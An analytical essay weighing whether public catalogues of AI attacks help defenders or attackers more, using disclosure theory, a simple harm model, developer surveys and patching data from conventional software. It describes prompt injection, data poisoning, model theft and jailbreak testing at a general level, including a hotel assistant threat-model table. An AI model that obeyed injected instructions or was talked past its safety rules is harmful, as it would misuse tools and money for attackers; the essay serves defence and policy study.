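| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

Swire's model clearly favours disclosure for open source and secrecy for the military. Publishing information that is already in the public domain changes little for either side. The abstract of Swire's article, forwarded to a mailing list in *Interesting article on security and disclosure* (Farber, 2004), gives the FBI and the CIA as an example of information sharing. Wider circulation could help both agencies a good deal, but it could also help the people they are trying to catch.

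Whether a secret is worth keeping depends largely on how often attackers can try. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a 2001 draft by Swire, describes a pit that a homeowner has covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees him fall in or hears about it from him will walk around it. The homeowner can restore the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones at unpredictable times. A hidden camera stays useful longer because a trespasser can walk past it without learning it is there.

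Attackers can repeatedly probe firewalls, mass-market software and encryption methods using few resources, so they soon discover any hidden defences. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton, summarises Swire's rule that secrecy doesn't help much when probing is this easy, but makes more sense when probing is impossible, pointless or takes a lot of resources.

Prompt injection against a public chatbot fits the case where attackers can probe easily, so hiding a general description of the technique probably wouldn't delay them long. Poisoning may be different if an attacker has to plant data and wait months for a developer to train a model on it, because he gets few attempts and learns slowly from them. Secrecy about which data the developer checks could then last longer. However, Swire was mostly concerned with whether owners should reveal their own defences, which a catalogue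 seldom does.

Swire also argues that disclosure helps more when a system has many outside users and its maker can't warn only the friendly ones or order them to install a defence. An army knows who its soldiers are and can give them orders. The publisher of a freely downloadable AI model often doesn't know who runs it or whether they are honest, so a public notice may be the only way to reach them. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can install a defence without telling users about the threat.

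This reasoning is weakest in its estimate of what attackers already know. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack, 2004) praises Swire's article but argues that estimating how much attackers learn from each attempt is harder than Swire allows. A defender who underestimates this learning may keep a secret in the mistaken belief that attackers will need weeks to work it out.

Shostack also compared the flow of information about flaws to three markets: a public one, a restricted one in which official groups share information, and an underground one. Outsiders don't know how well the underground market works. He added that attackers need only enough of the relevant information to succeed. Swire replied that, to the extent this is right, attackers are already closer to knowing what they need, so there is less reason to keep flaws secret.

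### When defenders can search faster

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, ask when a government should release information that might help terrorists. They find that this depends partly on whether the information helps people discover weaknesses or describes weaknesses the government already knows about.

In one model of discovery, the government and terrorists race to find weak targets, and releasing information speeds up both searches. Terrorists who search longer may find a better target, but the government finds and repairs more targets in the meantime. At some point the terrorists do better to stop searching and attack the best target they have found.

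The outcome depends on who makes better use of the information. If the government repairs weaknesses much faster than terrorists find them, releasing information can make a long search pointless, so terrorists attack early and seldom hit a valuable target. If terrorists are much better at searching, any release does harm. Shapiro and Siegel think this second case is very unlikely, because a government can draw on universities and companies while most terrorist groups have few researchers. However, groups with a safe haven have sometimes done their own research.

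One example is a fingerprint system that the United States used to stop known terrorists at its borders. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja took performance data on fingerprint readers from NIST's website and found that terrorists could evade the system by degrading the quality of their prints, a weakness that the officials who ran the system had never considered. The two researchers also found that asking people with poor prints to present more fingers would make the system work better, even against terrorists who knew exactly how it operated. The remedy therefore satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle.

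Publishing a weakness that the government already knows about makes terrorists more likely to learn of the target, but may also make the target easier to defend. Shapiro and Siegel expect publication to be worthwhile more often when the public is unlikely to blame officials much if an attack follows, when the information greatly reduces the chance that an attack succeeds, and when terrorists probably know of the weakness already. Anybody could see that trains carried dangerous chemicals a few blocks from the US Capitol, so discussing the trains would tell terrorists little. By contrast, if airport detectors routinely missed one class of explosive, terrorists would probably need a lot of research to find out, so the government should not publish the details.

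Most catalogue entries describe classes of attack, so they resemble the information in the race. A case study that names a product, such as MITRE's record of the attack on Proofpoint's filter, is closer to disclosing a known target.

Shapiro and Siegel also assume in their model that a government that finds a weakness can defend it, which may not be true for AI. A developer who discovers that her assistant is open to prompt injection may have no reliable defence, even if she finds the weakness before attackers do.

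### A simple model

These accounts name the factors but give no method for combining them. Johnston's *A Model for How to Disclose Physical Security Vulnerabilities* proposed one, a scoring tool called the Vulnerability Disclosure Index, for deciding how much to disclose about weaknesses in physical security and in what forum. The model below is much cruder, uses invented numbers, and serves only as an illustration.

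Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm per success. Four quantities describe what publication changes:

- k is the share of attackers who already know of the threat.
- r is the number of attempts an informed attacker makes for each one by an uninformed attacker, who might try the technique by chance.
- d is the share of defenders who act on the list.
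- m is the share of successful attacks that their mitigation prevents.

Suppose there are 100 attackers, with k = 0.8 and r = 5. Before publication, the 80 informed attackers make five attempts each and the other 20 make one each, for a total of 420. If one attempt in ten succeeds, 42 succeed. Publication informs the other 20, so attempts rise to 500, and successes would rise to 50 if defenders did nothing.

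But defenders also read the list. If 60% of them act on it and their mitigation prevents 95% of successes, it prevents 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%, of the 50 successes. That leaves 21.5, about half of the original 42. In general, publication multiplies harm by:

**[r / (1 + k(r − 1))] × (1 − dm)**

The part in square brackets is the increase in attempts, and the rest is the share of successes that defenders fail to prevent. A result below 1 means publication reduces harm. The table keeps r = 5 and d = 0.6.

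| | Strong mitigation (m = 0.95) | Weak mitigation (m = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Most attackers already know (k = 0.8) | 0.51 | 1.05 |
| Few attackers already know (k = 0.2) | 1.19 | 2.44 |

Publication reduces harm in only one of the four cases, where most attackers already know of the threat and the mitigation is strong. When the mitigation is strong but few attackers know of the threat (k = 0.2), publication increases harm by 19%, from 18 successful attacks to 21.5. The first case also has 21.5 successful attacks after publication, but it had more than that before.

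Under the formula, publication reduces harm when dm is greater than (1 − k)(1 − 1/r). When k = 0.2 and r = 5, the threshold is 0.64. Only 60% of defenders act, so even a perfect mitigation would not reach it. When k = 0.8, the threshold is 0.16, which a mediocre mitigation could exceed if enough defenders used it.

The threshold never exceeds 1 − k, however large r is. Publication therefore reduces harm if it leads defenders to prevent a larger share of successful attacks than the share of attackers it newly informs. Applying this rule doesn't require an estimate of how much more active informed attackers are. For example, a list that newly informs 30% of attackers but prevents 40% of successful attacks reduces harm for any value of r.

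The model also shows why Shevlane and Dafoe's whole-field rule matters. Suppose only 20% of attackers know of a threat today, but 80% soon will because other researchers are about to publish. A laboratory that treats those publications as inevitable uses k = 0.8 and gets 0.51. One that asks what would happen if nobody published uses k = 0.2 and gets 1.19. The attack and the strong mitigation are the same in both cases, so the choice of comparison determines whether the model favors publication.

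A publisher who uses the higher k should also use a lower d, because some defenders would have learned of the threat from the other papers anyway. With k = 0.8 and m = 0.95, publication still reduces harm if more than about 17% of defenders act because of it.

### When attackers change their aim

The formula treats each threat separately, but a list may lead attackers to switch from one technique to another. Suppose that attackers make 100 attempts with a technique that succeeds 5% of the time, then use a published list to find another that succeeds 20% of the time. If they move all 100 attempts to the new technique, successes rise from 5 to 20. The strong mitigation from the earlier example, with 60% of defenders acting, would reduce the 20 successes to 8.6, which is still more than 5. Defenders would have to prevent three quarters of the new technique's successes to bring the total back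 to 5.

The formula also assumes that attackers target prepared and unprepared companies equally often. If they can tell which 60% of companies have acted on the list, they may aim all their attempts at the other 40%. The mitigation then protects the companies that use it, but total harm doesn't fall.

When a government has several sites to protect, releasing information about one can lead terrorists to attack another that the government values more, just as adding protection to one site can in Bier and colleagues' model. Shapiro and Siegel therefore find that the government should release information about a site only if the chance that terrorists already know of it is above a threshold. The threshold is lower when releasing the information greatly improves defence.

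Publication can also reduce total harm if it leads attackers to switch from a technique that works to one that seldom does, or to a target that matters less.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, mitigation starts on the day of publication. In practice, attackers may read a list today while developers need months to change their products. In the most favourable case in the table, harm is 1.19 times its original level until the mitigation arrives and 0.51 times that level afterwards. Publication would therefore reduce total harm over the first year only if the mitigation arrived within about eight and a half months. If it arrived later, lower harm in subsequent years might still make up for the first year's increase.

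Publication can reduce harm by putting pressure on vendors. A company may know of a weakness and leave it unfixed because its customers would suffer most of the harm from an attack. Shapiro and Siegel describe American electricity companies that kept no spares for large custom-built transformers, although replacing one could take several months. The industry began to stockpile spare parts seriously only after many articles drew attention to the problem. In the model, such pressure would raise d.

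The model also treats m as fixed, but publishing a problem may attract researchers who find a better defence. Shapiro and Siegel point out that publishing basic information about the radiation from different materials can draw academic physicists to work on finding nuclear weapons in shipping containers, at little cost to the government. Research on a listed attack can also improve the attack, so publication may raise or lower m.

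Finally, attackers may become more skilled. The formula accounts for newly informed attackers trying more often, but not for them succeeding more often per attempt. In the most favourable case, attackers would have to nearly double their success rate to cancel the benefit of publication. When k = 0.8 and the mitigation is weak, publication already increases harm by 5%, and any improvement in attackers' skill would increase harm further.

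## Do developers defend their systems better because of the lists?

In the simple model, publishing a threat reduces harm only if enough defenders act on the list and their mitigations work. Supporters of publication have plausible reasons to expect both, but there are few surveys of AI developers, and most are old. The better evidence comes from ordinary software, where researchers can count repairs.

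### The case for publication

Defenders asked for a public catalogue. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. Only five said they had a working knowledge of the subject. One interviewee called attacks on ordinary software a "known unknown" and attacks on models an "unknown unknown". The team proposed that researchers register each new attack in a searchable public collection, preferably an extension of MITRE's ATT&CK, so that security analysts could look up attacks on software and models in one place. The ATLAS website opened the following year.

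A catalogue gives people a shared vocabulary. If a data scientist says that a model "leaks", she may mean that it repeats its training data, that outsiders can work out whose records were in the data, or that somebody can copy the model itself. These attacks need different defences, and a catalogue has a separate name for each. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, reports that without such a vocabulary teams often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality. It suggests using ATLAS to help with threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system and how. The endorsement is fairly cautious, since Thoughtworks files ATLAS under "Assess", its label for things worth exploring.

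A catalogue also lets people who are not security specialists do threat modelling. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 82% said they knew about machine learning, 34.5% about security and 28.7% about attacks on machine learning. Most of those who didn't report knowing about the attacks probably couldn't list the main classes from memory, but they could read a catalogue, check whether each entry applies to their product, and turn the relevant entries into a test plan.

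Buyers can use the same list. Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts assumed popular machine-learning toolkits were already secure against deliberate manipulation, and one organisation that rented its models expected the provider to handle that security. A buyer with a list can write this expectation into a contract by requiring the supplier to test its product against the listed classes of attack, hand over the results and say which attacks it can't stop. A supplier that refuses may lose the sale, and after an incident it can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

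Catalogues influence purchases in ordinary computer security. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues found at least 19 security vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising. The paper also cites a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked.

Supporters must also show that these benefits exceed the help to attackers. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys 50 papers on attacks and defences, most of which involve diffusion models, programs that generate images or text by removing noise step by step. It argues that collecting this work does more good than harm because the work is already public, and a clear overview helps defenders, evaluators and policymakers more than it helps attackers who are willing to read several dozen papers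 anyway. The survey describes in general terms how the attacks work and leaves out harmful prompts and attack code.

This is a good argument about determined attackers, who already have what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. It doesn't cover attackers who might read one survey but would never read several dozen papers. Alotaibi and Ahmed write elsewhere in the survey that it supports both attackers and defenders. They report, for instance, that nobody had yet published a test of four diffusion-based defences against an attacker who knew how they worked. Both a developer about to rely on one of these defences and an attacker trying to break it would want to know that.

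A survey of attacks may also favour defenders because it saves them more reading. An attacker can stop reading once he finds one method that works, while a defender has to know about all the methods that might work against her. The survey helps her only if she can act on what she reads.

Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) make a similar argument in *AVISE* about a free tool that automatically attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. They concede that criminals could use it too, but argue that if researchers stopped publishing such tools, security would stagnate, only malicious people would have sophisticated tools, and costly incidents would increase. They also ask users who find a flaw to follow coordinated disclosure.

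The argument for publishing attack tools assumes that criminals already have good tools or would soon build them. If it holds for tools, the risk of helping attackers should be even less of an objection to publishing lists, because a list gives an unskilled attacker much less. However, a list also gives defenders less, since they have to build the tests themselves.

### How a team uses a catalogue

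Suppose a hotel chain is building an assistant that reads guests' emails, looks up their bookings and issues refunds. The assistant runs on a supplier's language model, which the hotel has trained further on old correspondence. The hotel's programmers know little about attacks on AI.

The programmers begin by drawing the system's components, the data that passes between them, and the places where a stranger can enter input. The drawing makes it obvious that anybody with an email account can write to a model that can spend the hotel's money. The programmers then match each part to catalogue entries, choose mitigations, test them, and record the remaining risks.

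| Part of the system | Catalogue entry | Mitigation | Test | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Prompt injection | The assistant can open only the sender's own booking | Send emails with harmless planted instructions | Some planted instructions will still work |
| Refund tool | Excessive agency, or giving a model more power than it needs | A clerk approves refunds above €50 | Request €51 and see whether a clerk is asked | Small fraudulent refunds |
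| Old correspondence | Data poisoning | Staff exclude files of unknown origin from training | Add a marked dummy file and see whether staff catch it | A dishonest employee could still add text |
| Supplier's model | Supply chain | The contract requires test results and notice of changes | Repeat all tests after each update | The hotel can't inspect the original training data |

Matching threats to the lists takes more judgement than the table suggests. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a threat-modelling method for applications built on language models, starts from OWASP's short list, adds threats from ATLAS, and includes a table that translates between the two. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) matches 17 types of threat to both OWASP's list and NIST SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls, to choose defences. One of its threats falls under two of OWASP's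 headings, insecure plugins and excessive agency, and the hotel's refund tool might too. Counting the headings a team has dealt with therefore doesn't show how many problems it has solved.

That mapping uses OWASP's 2023 list, not the 2025 one. The code LLM05 meant supply-chain vulnerabilities in the 2023 list but means improper handling of a model's output in the 2025 list. If the programmers write "LLM05" in their records without the edition, the next auditor may check for the wrong vulnerability.

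The €50 limit reduces what an attacker gains from prompt injection but doesn't stop it, so a programmer who looked only for a way to stop prompt injection would have missed the limit.

Testing needs more than one attempt, because a language model may respond differently each time. Lempinen and colleagues used 25 scripted conversations to try to talk models past their safety rules. When a second language model adapted the script during the conversation, nine recent models each failed between 2 and 21 of the 25 cases. Even for the best result, two failures in 25, the true failure rate could be as high as 25% (95% confidence interval 2% to 25%).

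Lempinen and colleagues also had a language model mark the answers, then checked its marks by hand. With the adapted script, 92% of its marks were correct. With the unadapted script, 44 of the 60 answers it marked as failures were false alarms. The hotel could use such a tool to find suspicious answers, but somebody should read them before the programmers spend a month on repairs.

The last column of the table records the risks the hotel has accepted. It should name the person who accepted each one, and the programmers should review it when the catalogue changes or the assistant gets a new power. The hotel should also keep it private, because it lists the gaps in one particular system's defences.

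The programmers would probably have thought of refund fraud without a list, but they are less likely to have thought of someone tampering with old emails. To measure what a list contributes, a researcher would have to count only the improvements that programmers were unlikely to make without it, and then find out whether those improvements stopped any attacks.

### Surveys of practice

Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations before ATLAS existed. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 were in fields such as banking, health care and security, where one would expect unusual care. Yet 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they did not secure their machine-learning systems and lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction gives 25 out of 28, which conflicts with its table.) Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst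 said that the top threats were phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

Grosse and colleagues surveyed a larger and more varied group, from at least 26 countries. They found that evasion and poisoning happened in practice, though their participants worried more about ordinary security problems. Organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. People who already knew about attacks on machine learning rated individual attacks as more worrying.

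A good catalogue might teach a team about an attack and persuade its members that they could be targets, so both findings are encouraging for publishers, but neither shows that catalogues have these effects. An organisation with more defences may notice more attacks, which would produce the same correlation. A worried engineer may also lack the money or authority to change anything. The sample may make the industry look better informed than it is, because some of the people the researchers approached declined, saying they knew too little.

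Some of the participants' lack of concern was reasonable. They often judged an attack irrelevant because the way they used their model made the attack infeasible. A company whose model never receives data from outsiders has little reason to buy a defence against altered images, but it would score lower on a survey that counts defences, even though its decision was sensible.

The most recent and smallest of these surveys is *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which questioned 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Kakkad and colleagues found that concern about attacks on machine learning correlated with education (p = 0.017) and work experience (p = 0.035) in security. They found no correlation with education or experience in machine learning itself, and conclude that machine-learning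 engineers in particular need security education.

That may be good advice, but a sample of 12 people can't support much of a conclusion. The result for work experience in machine learning (p = 0.056) just missed the usual 0.05 threshold, so one different answer might have made it statistically significant. Kakkad and colleagues also had students at Carnegie Mellon University poison the training data of practice systems, and report that the exercise interested them. They didn't measure whether the students later built safer products.

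No published study appears to isolate the effect of an AI attack catalogue on security. Repeating the 2020 interviews today would not isolate it, because any improvement in the answers could also be due to language models, publicised attacks and new laws, which arrived in the same years as the catalogues. A better study would give a catalogue to a randomly chosen half of a group of development teams, then have the same red team attack all their products. It would be expensive and need many teams, but it would not be technically difficult.

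### How quickly organisations repair ordinary software

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of software flaws that attackers are known to have used. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), by the security ratings company Bitsight, found that organisations repaired listed flaws in a median of about six months, compared with about 20 months for other flaws.

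Part of the difference could come from a legal order. When CISA created the catalogue in November 2021, it ordered civilian federal agencies to fix every listed flaw by a deadline, normally two weeks for recent flaws. Bitsight found that these agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet the deadlines. This only roughly indicates the order's effect, because agencies also differ from companies in budget, staff and equipment. The order can't directly explain most of the gap between six months and 20, because it didn't apply to the great majority of the organisations Bitsight observed.

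The list may not explain the gap either. CISA adds a flaw because attackers are using it, and by then the software's maker may have issued urgent warnings and newspapers may have reported the attacks. Many organisations would have hurried to repair such a flaw even if CISA had never listed it. It would be fairer to compare how quickly organisations repaired the same flaw before CISA listed it and in the weeks after.

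KEV also has two features that AI catalogues lack. CISA lists a flaw only if there is a clear action to take against it, such as installing an update, and each entry names a product, so computer owners can check whether they have it. The ATLAS entry on prompt injection offers neither an update to install nor a quick way for readers to tell how exposed they are. Developers may therefore take longer than six months to act on an AI catalogue.

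OWASP's original Top 10, for web applications, is a closer match because it lists kinds of weakness rather than individual flaws. Veracode, which sells tools that scan programs for flaws, reported in *State of Software Security 2025* that 52% of the applications it tested had no flaw from the list, up from 32% five years earlier. Over the same period, the average time to repair a flaw rose from 171 days to 252.

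These are a vendor's figures about customers who pay to have their programs tested and probably take more care than most. OWASP also revised the list in 2021, so the applications were not all tested against quite the same list. Better programming tools may have prevented many of the flaws without anybody consulting a list. The improvement is still substantial, and it is consistent with the view that a famous list makes software safer, but it has been slow. OWASP first published the list in 2003, and more than two decades later nearly half of the tested applications still had a flaw from it, although programmers know how to prevent most of the flaws listed. A publisher of AI attacks should hesitate to assume that most developers will act within a year or two.

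Microsoft's experience in the 2000s suggests that developers need more than lists. After a worm called Code Red spread through its server software in 2001, the company stopped new development for two months and paired its developers with security experts to fix known flaws. This grew into a permanent process called the Security Development Lifecycle. According to Kumar and colleagues, Windows Vista had 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP, and SQL Server 2005 had 91% fewer than SQL Server 2000. These are Microsoft's comparisons of its own products, and they leave out unreported flaws. But if the process caused even half of the decline, it did so with staff, time and the authority to delay a product, which a free list doesn't provide.

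### When the catalogue becomes a checklist

Thoughtworks hopes that a shared vocabulary will prevent box-ticking, but critics object that the vocabulary can itself become a checklist. Security teams often present their use of ATT&CK as a coloured chart, marking a technique green as soon as they have a rule for detecting it. Managers, consultants and customers then compare how much of each chart is green.

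Virkud and colleagues examined the detection rules in three commercial security products, as of October 2022, to see how meaningful ATT&CK coverage is. Each product had at least one rule for 48% to 55% of ATT&CK's 191 techniques. Without the rules for low-risk and medium-risk events, which analysts are less likely to prioritize, coverage fell to 25–26%.

Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Virkud and colleagues found that detecting these often wasn't practical. A rule might set off too many false alarms, require knowledge of the customer's network, or concern something that happens outside the customer's computers. Only two of the seven techniques for acquiring resources before an attack had a rule in any product. Similarly, the preparation techniques in ATLAS often have no mitigation. A vendor that wanted a rule for every technique would have to add rules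 that do little or no good.

Virkud and colleagues then compared rules for 37 specific threats, such as a piece of malware or a group of hackers, that at least two rule sets addressed. Vendors sometimes labelled rules for the same behaviour with different techniques, and each label was defensible. Two products could therefore catch the same attack but count as covering different techniques. The researchers conclude that ATT&CK is useful for explaining an alarm but that coverage is a poor measure of a product's ability to detect attacks. One vendor agreed when the researchers discussed the results with it.

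MITRE has since made a similar point about its own catalogue. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) explains that attackers can carry out one technique in several ways, and a rule may detect only some of them. If a team's rules detect two of eight known ways, Feffer would report coverage of 2/8, but an ordinary chart would show the technique as green. The rules may also be poor. An attacker can evade a rule that looks for a particular file name by renaming the file, and a rule that responds to common, innocent events will produce many false alarms. Two organisations can therefore have very different defences against a technique that both their charts show as green. Feffer's colleagues at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense have applied this approach to 144 detection rules for Windows and to the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Western governments link to China. They too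 report that there can be gaps despite high coverage.

All this work concerns ordinary intrusions, but the same mistake is easy to make with ATLAS or OWASP. The hotel's programmers might install a filter for suspicious emails and mark prompt injection as done, although the filter stopped only two of the eight variants they tried. They would be worse off than if they had left the box empty, because nobody would look at the problem again. But a company that had never considered attacks on its model would probably gain something from ticking ten boxes, even carelessly. The objection applies mainly to organisations that would otherwise have studied their own systems.

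A list limited to ten entries also can't give every attack its own heading. Model theft was the last entry in OWASP's 2023 list, but the 2025 list covers it under "Unbounded Consumption". A team that reads only the headings may therefore stop asking about theft, although it is no less harmful than before. Six of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed chose model theft as the attack that would affect them most.

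The choice of attacks on a list can also draw attention to ones that developers have overlooked. When Kumar and colleagues showed the organisations a list of 11 attacks and asked each to pick the worst, none chose an attack through the machine-learning supply chain. Each could pick only one, so this doesn't prove that they thought it unimportant. Three years later, OWASP put supply-chain vulnerabilities fifth on its list, which gave readers who had not thought much about them a reason to do so.

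Nobody seems to have measured whether developers neglect what OWASP leaves out. Virkud and colleagues did find that the three security products favoured the same techniques to a statistically significant degree. This could mean that vendors copy one another's priorities, or only that the same techniques are easy for all the products to detect. ATLAS isn't limited to ten entries, but most small companies don't have time to read all of it. A reasonable compromise for them is to follow the order used in *ThreMoLIA*, starting with OWASP's ten headings and then searching ATLAS for the components in their own drawing.

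## Do attackers use what defenders publish?

Attackers heavily use published tools and exploit code. There is less evidence that they act on written reports, and very little about bare lists of attack vectors. Findings about tools don't apply to lists, because an attacker with only a list has far more left to do.

### The dispute over offensive tools

Security professionals often publish the programs they use to test their clients' defences. Examples include Metasploit, a toolkit for building and launching exploits, and Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows computers. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's simulated attacks, describes a long-running dispute over this practice. Some argue that publishing offensive tools makes attacks easier and causes harm sooner. Others answer that defenders need the same tools,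 that secrecy doesn't make systems secure, and that capable attackers will work out the methods anyway.

Fussell gives examples of publication helping both attackers and defenders. Government-backed hackers adopted Mimikatz almost as soon as it came out, and ransomware gangs have used published programs for controlling the computers they break into. But for several well-known techniques, publication also led to defences: one person described the method, another built a tool and a third worked out how to detect it. Fussell thinks that sharing among professionals usually does more good than harm if publishers consider their audience, though he offers no data.

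Both camps accept that attackers use published tools, but they disagree about what attackers would do without them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the question of counterfactual possession. Some attackers could write or buy an equivalent, so counting the attacks that involve a published tool overstates the harm from publishing it.

### Exploit code and the attacks that follow

Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* covers 59,695 flaws that received CVE numbers from 2017 to 2020. Kenna, which sells software for deciding which flaws to repair first, commissioned the study and supplied scan and repair records from nearly 500 organisations. Fortinet, which makes security equipment, contributed records of attacks. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

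| | Flaws with published exploit code | Flaws without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all flaws | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| Attacked flaws, as a share of all flaws | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Chance that attackers used such a flaw | 20% | 2.6% |

Flaws with published exploit code were about eight times as likely to be attacked as those without it. Among the attacked flaws, those with code also drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity and affected six times as many organisations. Kenna Security's *How a Private Dust-Up over Publicizing Exploits Became Very Public* attributes about 85% of all attack activity to flaws with published code. Still, roughly two thirds of the attacked flaws had no published code that the researchers knew of, so attackers often managed without it.

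Cyentia, the research firm that did the analysis, also found that attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the maker's patch than when the patch was first. The gap was 47 days in the previous volume, which covered 473 attacked flaws from 2019, but Cyentia warns that the figure grows with the length of the period studied.

Organisations took longer to repair flaws when exploit code was published before the patch, an average of 63 days against 53 in the first year, so early code does not seem to have hurried them. Security firms' detection rules also tended to arrive later in these cases, which makes it less likely that attacks only seemed earlier because published code helped the firms recognise them. Cyentia concludes that publishing code before a patch helps attackers more than defenders.

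The report claims to have ruled out all other explanations, but it left out an obvious one. Easy flaws in popular programs attract both researchers who write exploit code and criminals, who might have exploited those flaws without the published code. This alone could produce a large gap between the exploitation rates of flaws with and without published code. Suppose attackers use 40% of easy flaws and 1% of hard ones, whether or not anyone publishes code, and researchers publish code for 100 of 200 easy flaws and 100 of 2,000 hard ones. Attackers then use 41 of the 200 flaws with code (about 20%) and 59 of the 2,000 without it (about 3%). The gap in this example is nearly as wide as the real one, although publication had no effect.

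If criminals are already attacking a flaw that has no patch, researchers may write exploit code in response. Early code and early attacks would then be correlated even if the code didn't cause the attacks.

Comparing attacks on the same flaws before and after exploit code appears avoids mixing easy flaws with hard ones. The first *Prioritization to Prediction* report, from Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, found that detected attacks rose fivefold when exploit code came out. But half of all exploits appeared within two weeks of the flaw's publication, so the announcement of the flaw may have caused some of the rise. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes a case in which decoy computers recorded attacks on a flaw in a Fortinet product within six days of a published proof of concept, but nobody knows how long those attackers would have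 needed without it.

Published code very probably increases attacks, because it saves attackers work and they visibly reuse it. The factor of 15 probably overstates the increase.

The damage also depends on the product. Users of Google and Microsoft software fixed half of their flaws in about 22 days, while users of Linux and SAP software took about 900. Cyentia attributes the faster fixes to Google's and Microsoft's frequent automatic updates and well-organised handling of reported flaws. Attackers using exploit code released a month after a patch would therefore find far fewer unpatched targets among Google and Microsoft users than among Linux and SAP users.

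### Immediate and delayed disclosure

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares flaws that their finders immediately made public with flaws that they first reported privately. It uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to the researchers' post on the LSE Business Review blog. Immediate disclosure made a first attack more likely, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms.

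The total number of attacks was about the same under both policies, because attacks on immediately disclosed flaws also ended sooner. Ransbotham and Mitra infer that defenders had installed countermeasures earlier and that attackers moved on once their attempts stopped working. They decline to conclude that private reporting is better.

The same number of attacks can do more harm if they come earlier, because an attack in the first week, before a firm has prepared, is more likely to succeed than one in the tenth. Immediate disclosure also made more difference in periods when people reported many flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overstretched security staff. The study doesn't measure the effect of exploit code separately, since a public announcement may or may not include any.

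In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) report results more favourable to publication. They searched records from 14 decoy computers in 2002 and 2003 for attacks on 328 flaws. Attacks on a secret flaw slowly increased until somebody published it, then fell rapidly. Patching an already public flaw reduced attacks, although they slowly rose again later. Patching a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, followed by a gradual decline.

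The spike suggests that attackers learn from the patch itself. They can compare the old program with the repaired one to see what changed, so a maker who fixes a flaw without announcing it may still reveal it. Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of the study says the results are consistent with patches giving attackers crucial information.

The decoys recorded attacks on only 44 of the 328 flaws, so the sample was small. Decoys also can't show how attackers behave when they want to rob a particular company. The study is more than 20 years old, so it is better evidence that attackers respond to disclosures than of how strongly they respond today.

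### Attackers who read threat reports

Some hackers read the reports that security companies publish on hacking groups, which include the internet addresses and programs the groups use. In *Contagious Interview*, Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion studied North Korean operators who target job seekers with infected files. The operators consulted at least three services that track malicious software and websites, to find out whether anybody had detected their equipment and to look for replacements.

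One of the services was Validin, which employs two of the study's three researchers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Exploit Threat Intel Platforms For Phishing*, the group registered several accounts there within hours of a blog post about Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. The group had used some of the email addresses in earlier operations, and Validin quickly blocked them.

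This is direct evidence that attackers promptly read what defenders publish. But the operators wanted to learn what defenders knew about them, not to find new methods of attack. They also made only limited changes to avoid detection, even though they knew defenders could see their equipment. Publishing the addresses may have harmed defenders less than one would expect.

The case may not be typical. Researchers noticed these readers because they opened accounts with email addresses that Validin could recognise. A more careful group could have read the blog post without being noticed.

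### How many listed flaws attackers use

The CVE list has grown much faster than the number of flaws that attackers are known to use. The American national database published about 29,000 CVEs in 2023, 40,000 in 2024, 48,000 in 2025 and 85,000 by October 2026, according to @IT (2026). In April 2026, a Cisco engineer had forecast 70,135 for the whole year (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). CVEs roughly tripled from 2023 to 2026, while additions to CISA's KEV catalogue of exploited flaws rose by only about 44%.

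Estimates of the share of CVEs that attackers ever use are all low. FedTech's *How Does AI Affect Cyber Resilience for Federal Agencies?* (2026) cites a figure from the security company VulnCheck. For flaws from 2019, the security firm Duo reports the total, and *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020), from Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security, reports how many were attacked.

| Source | Flaws | Share that attackers used |
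|---|---|---|
| Kenna and Cyentia, volume 6 | Published in 2019 | 473 of more than 17,000, or just under 3% |
| Kenna and Cyentia, volume 7 | Published 2017–2020 | 3.7% |
| VulnCheck | Newly published in a given year | Roughly 1% |
| CISA, from @IT's figures | 888 KEV additions against some 202,000 CVEs, 2023–2026 | About 0.4% |

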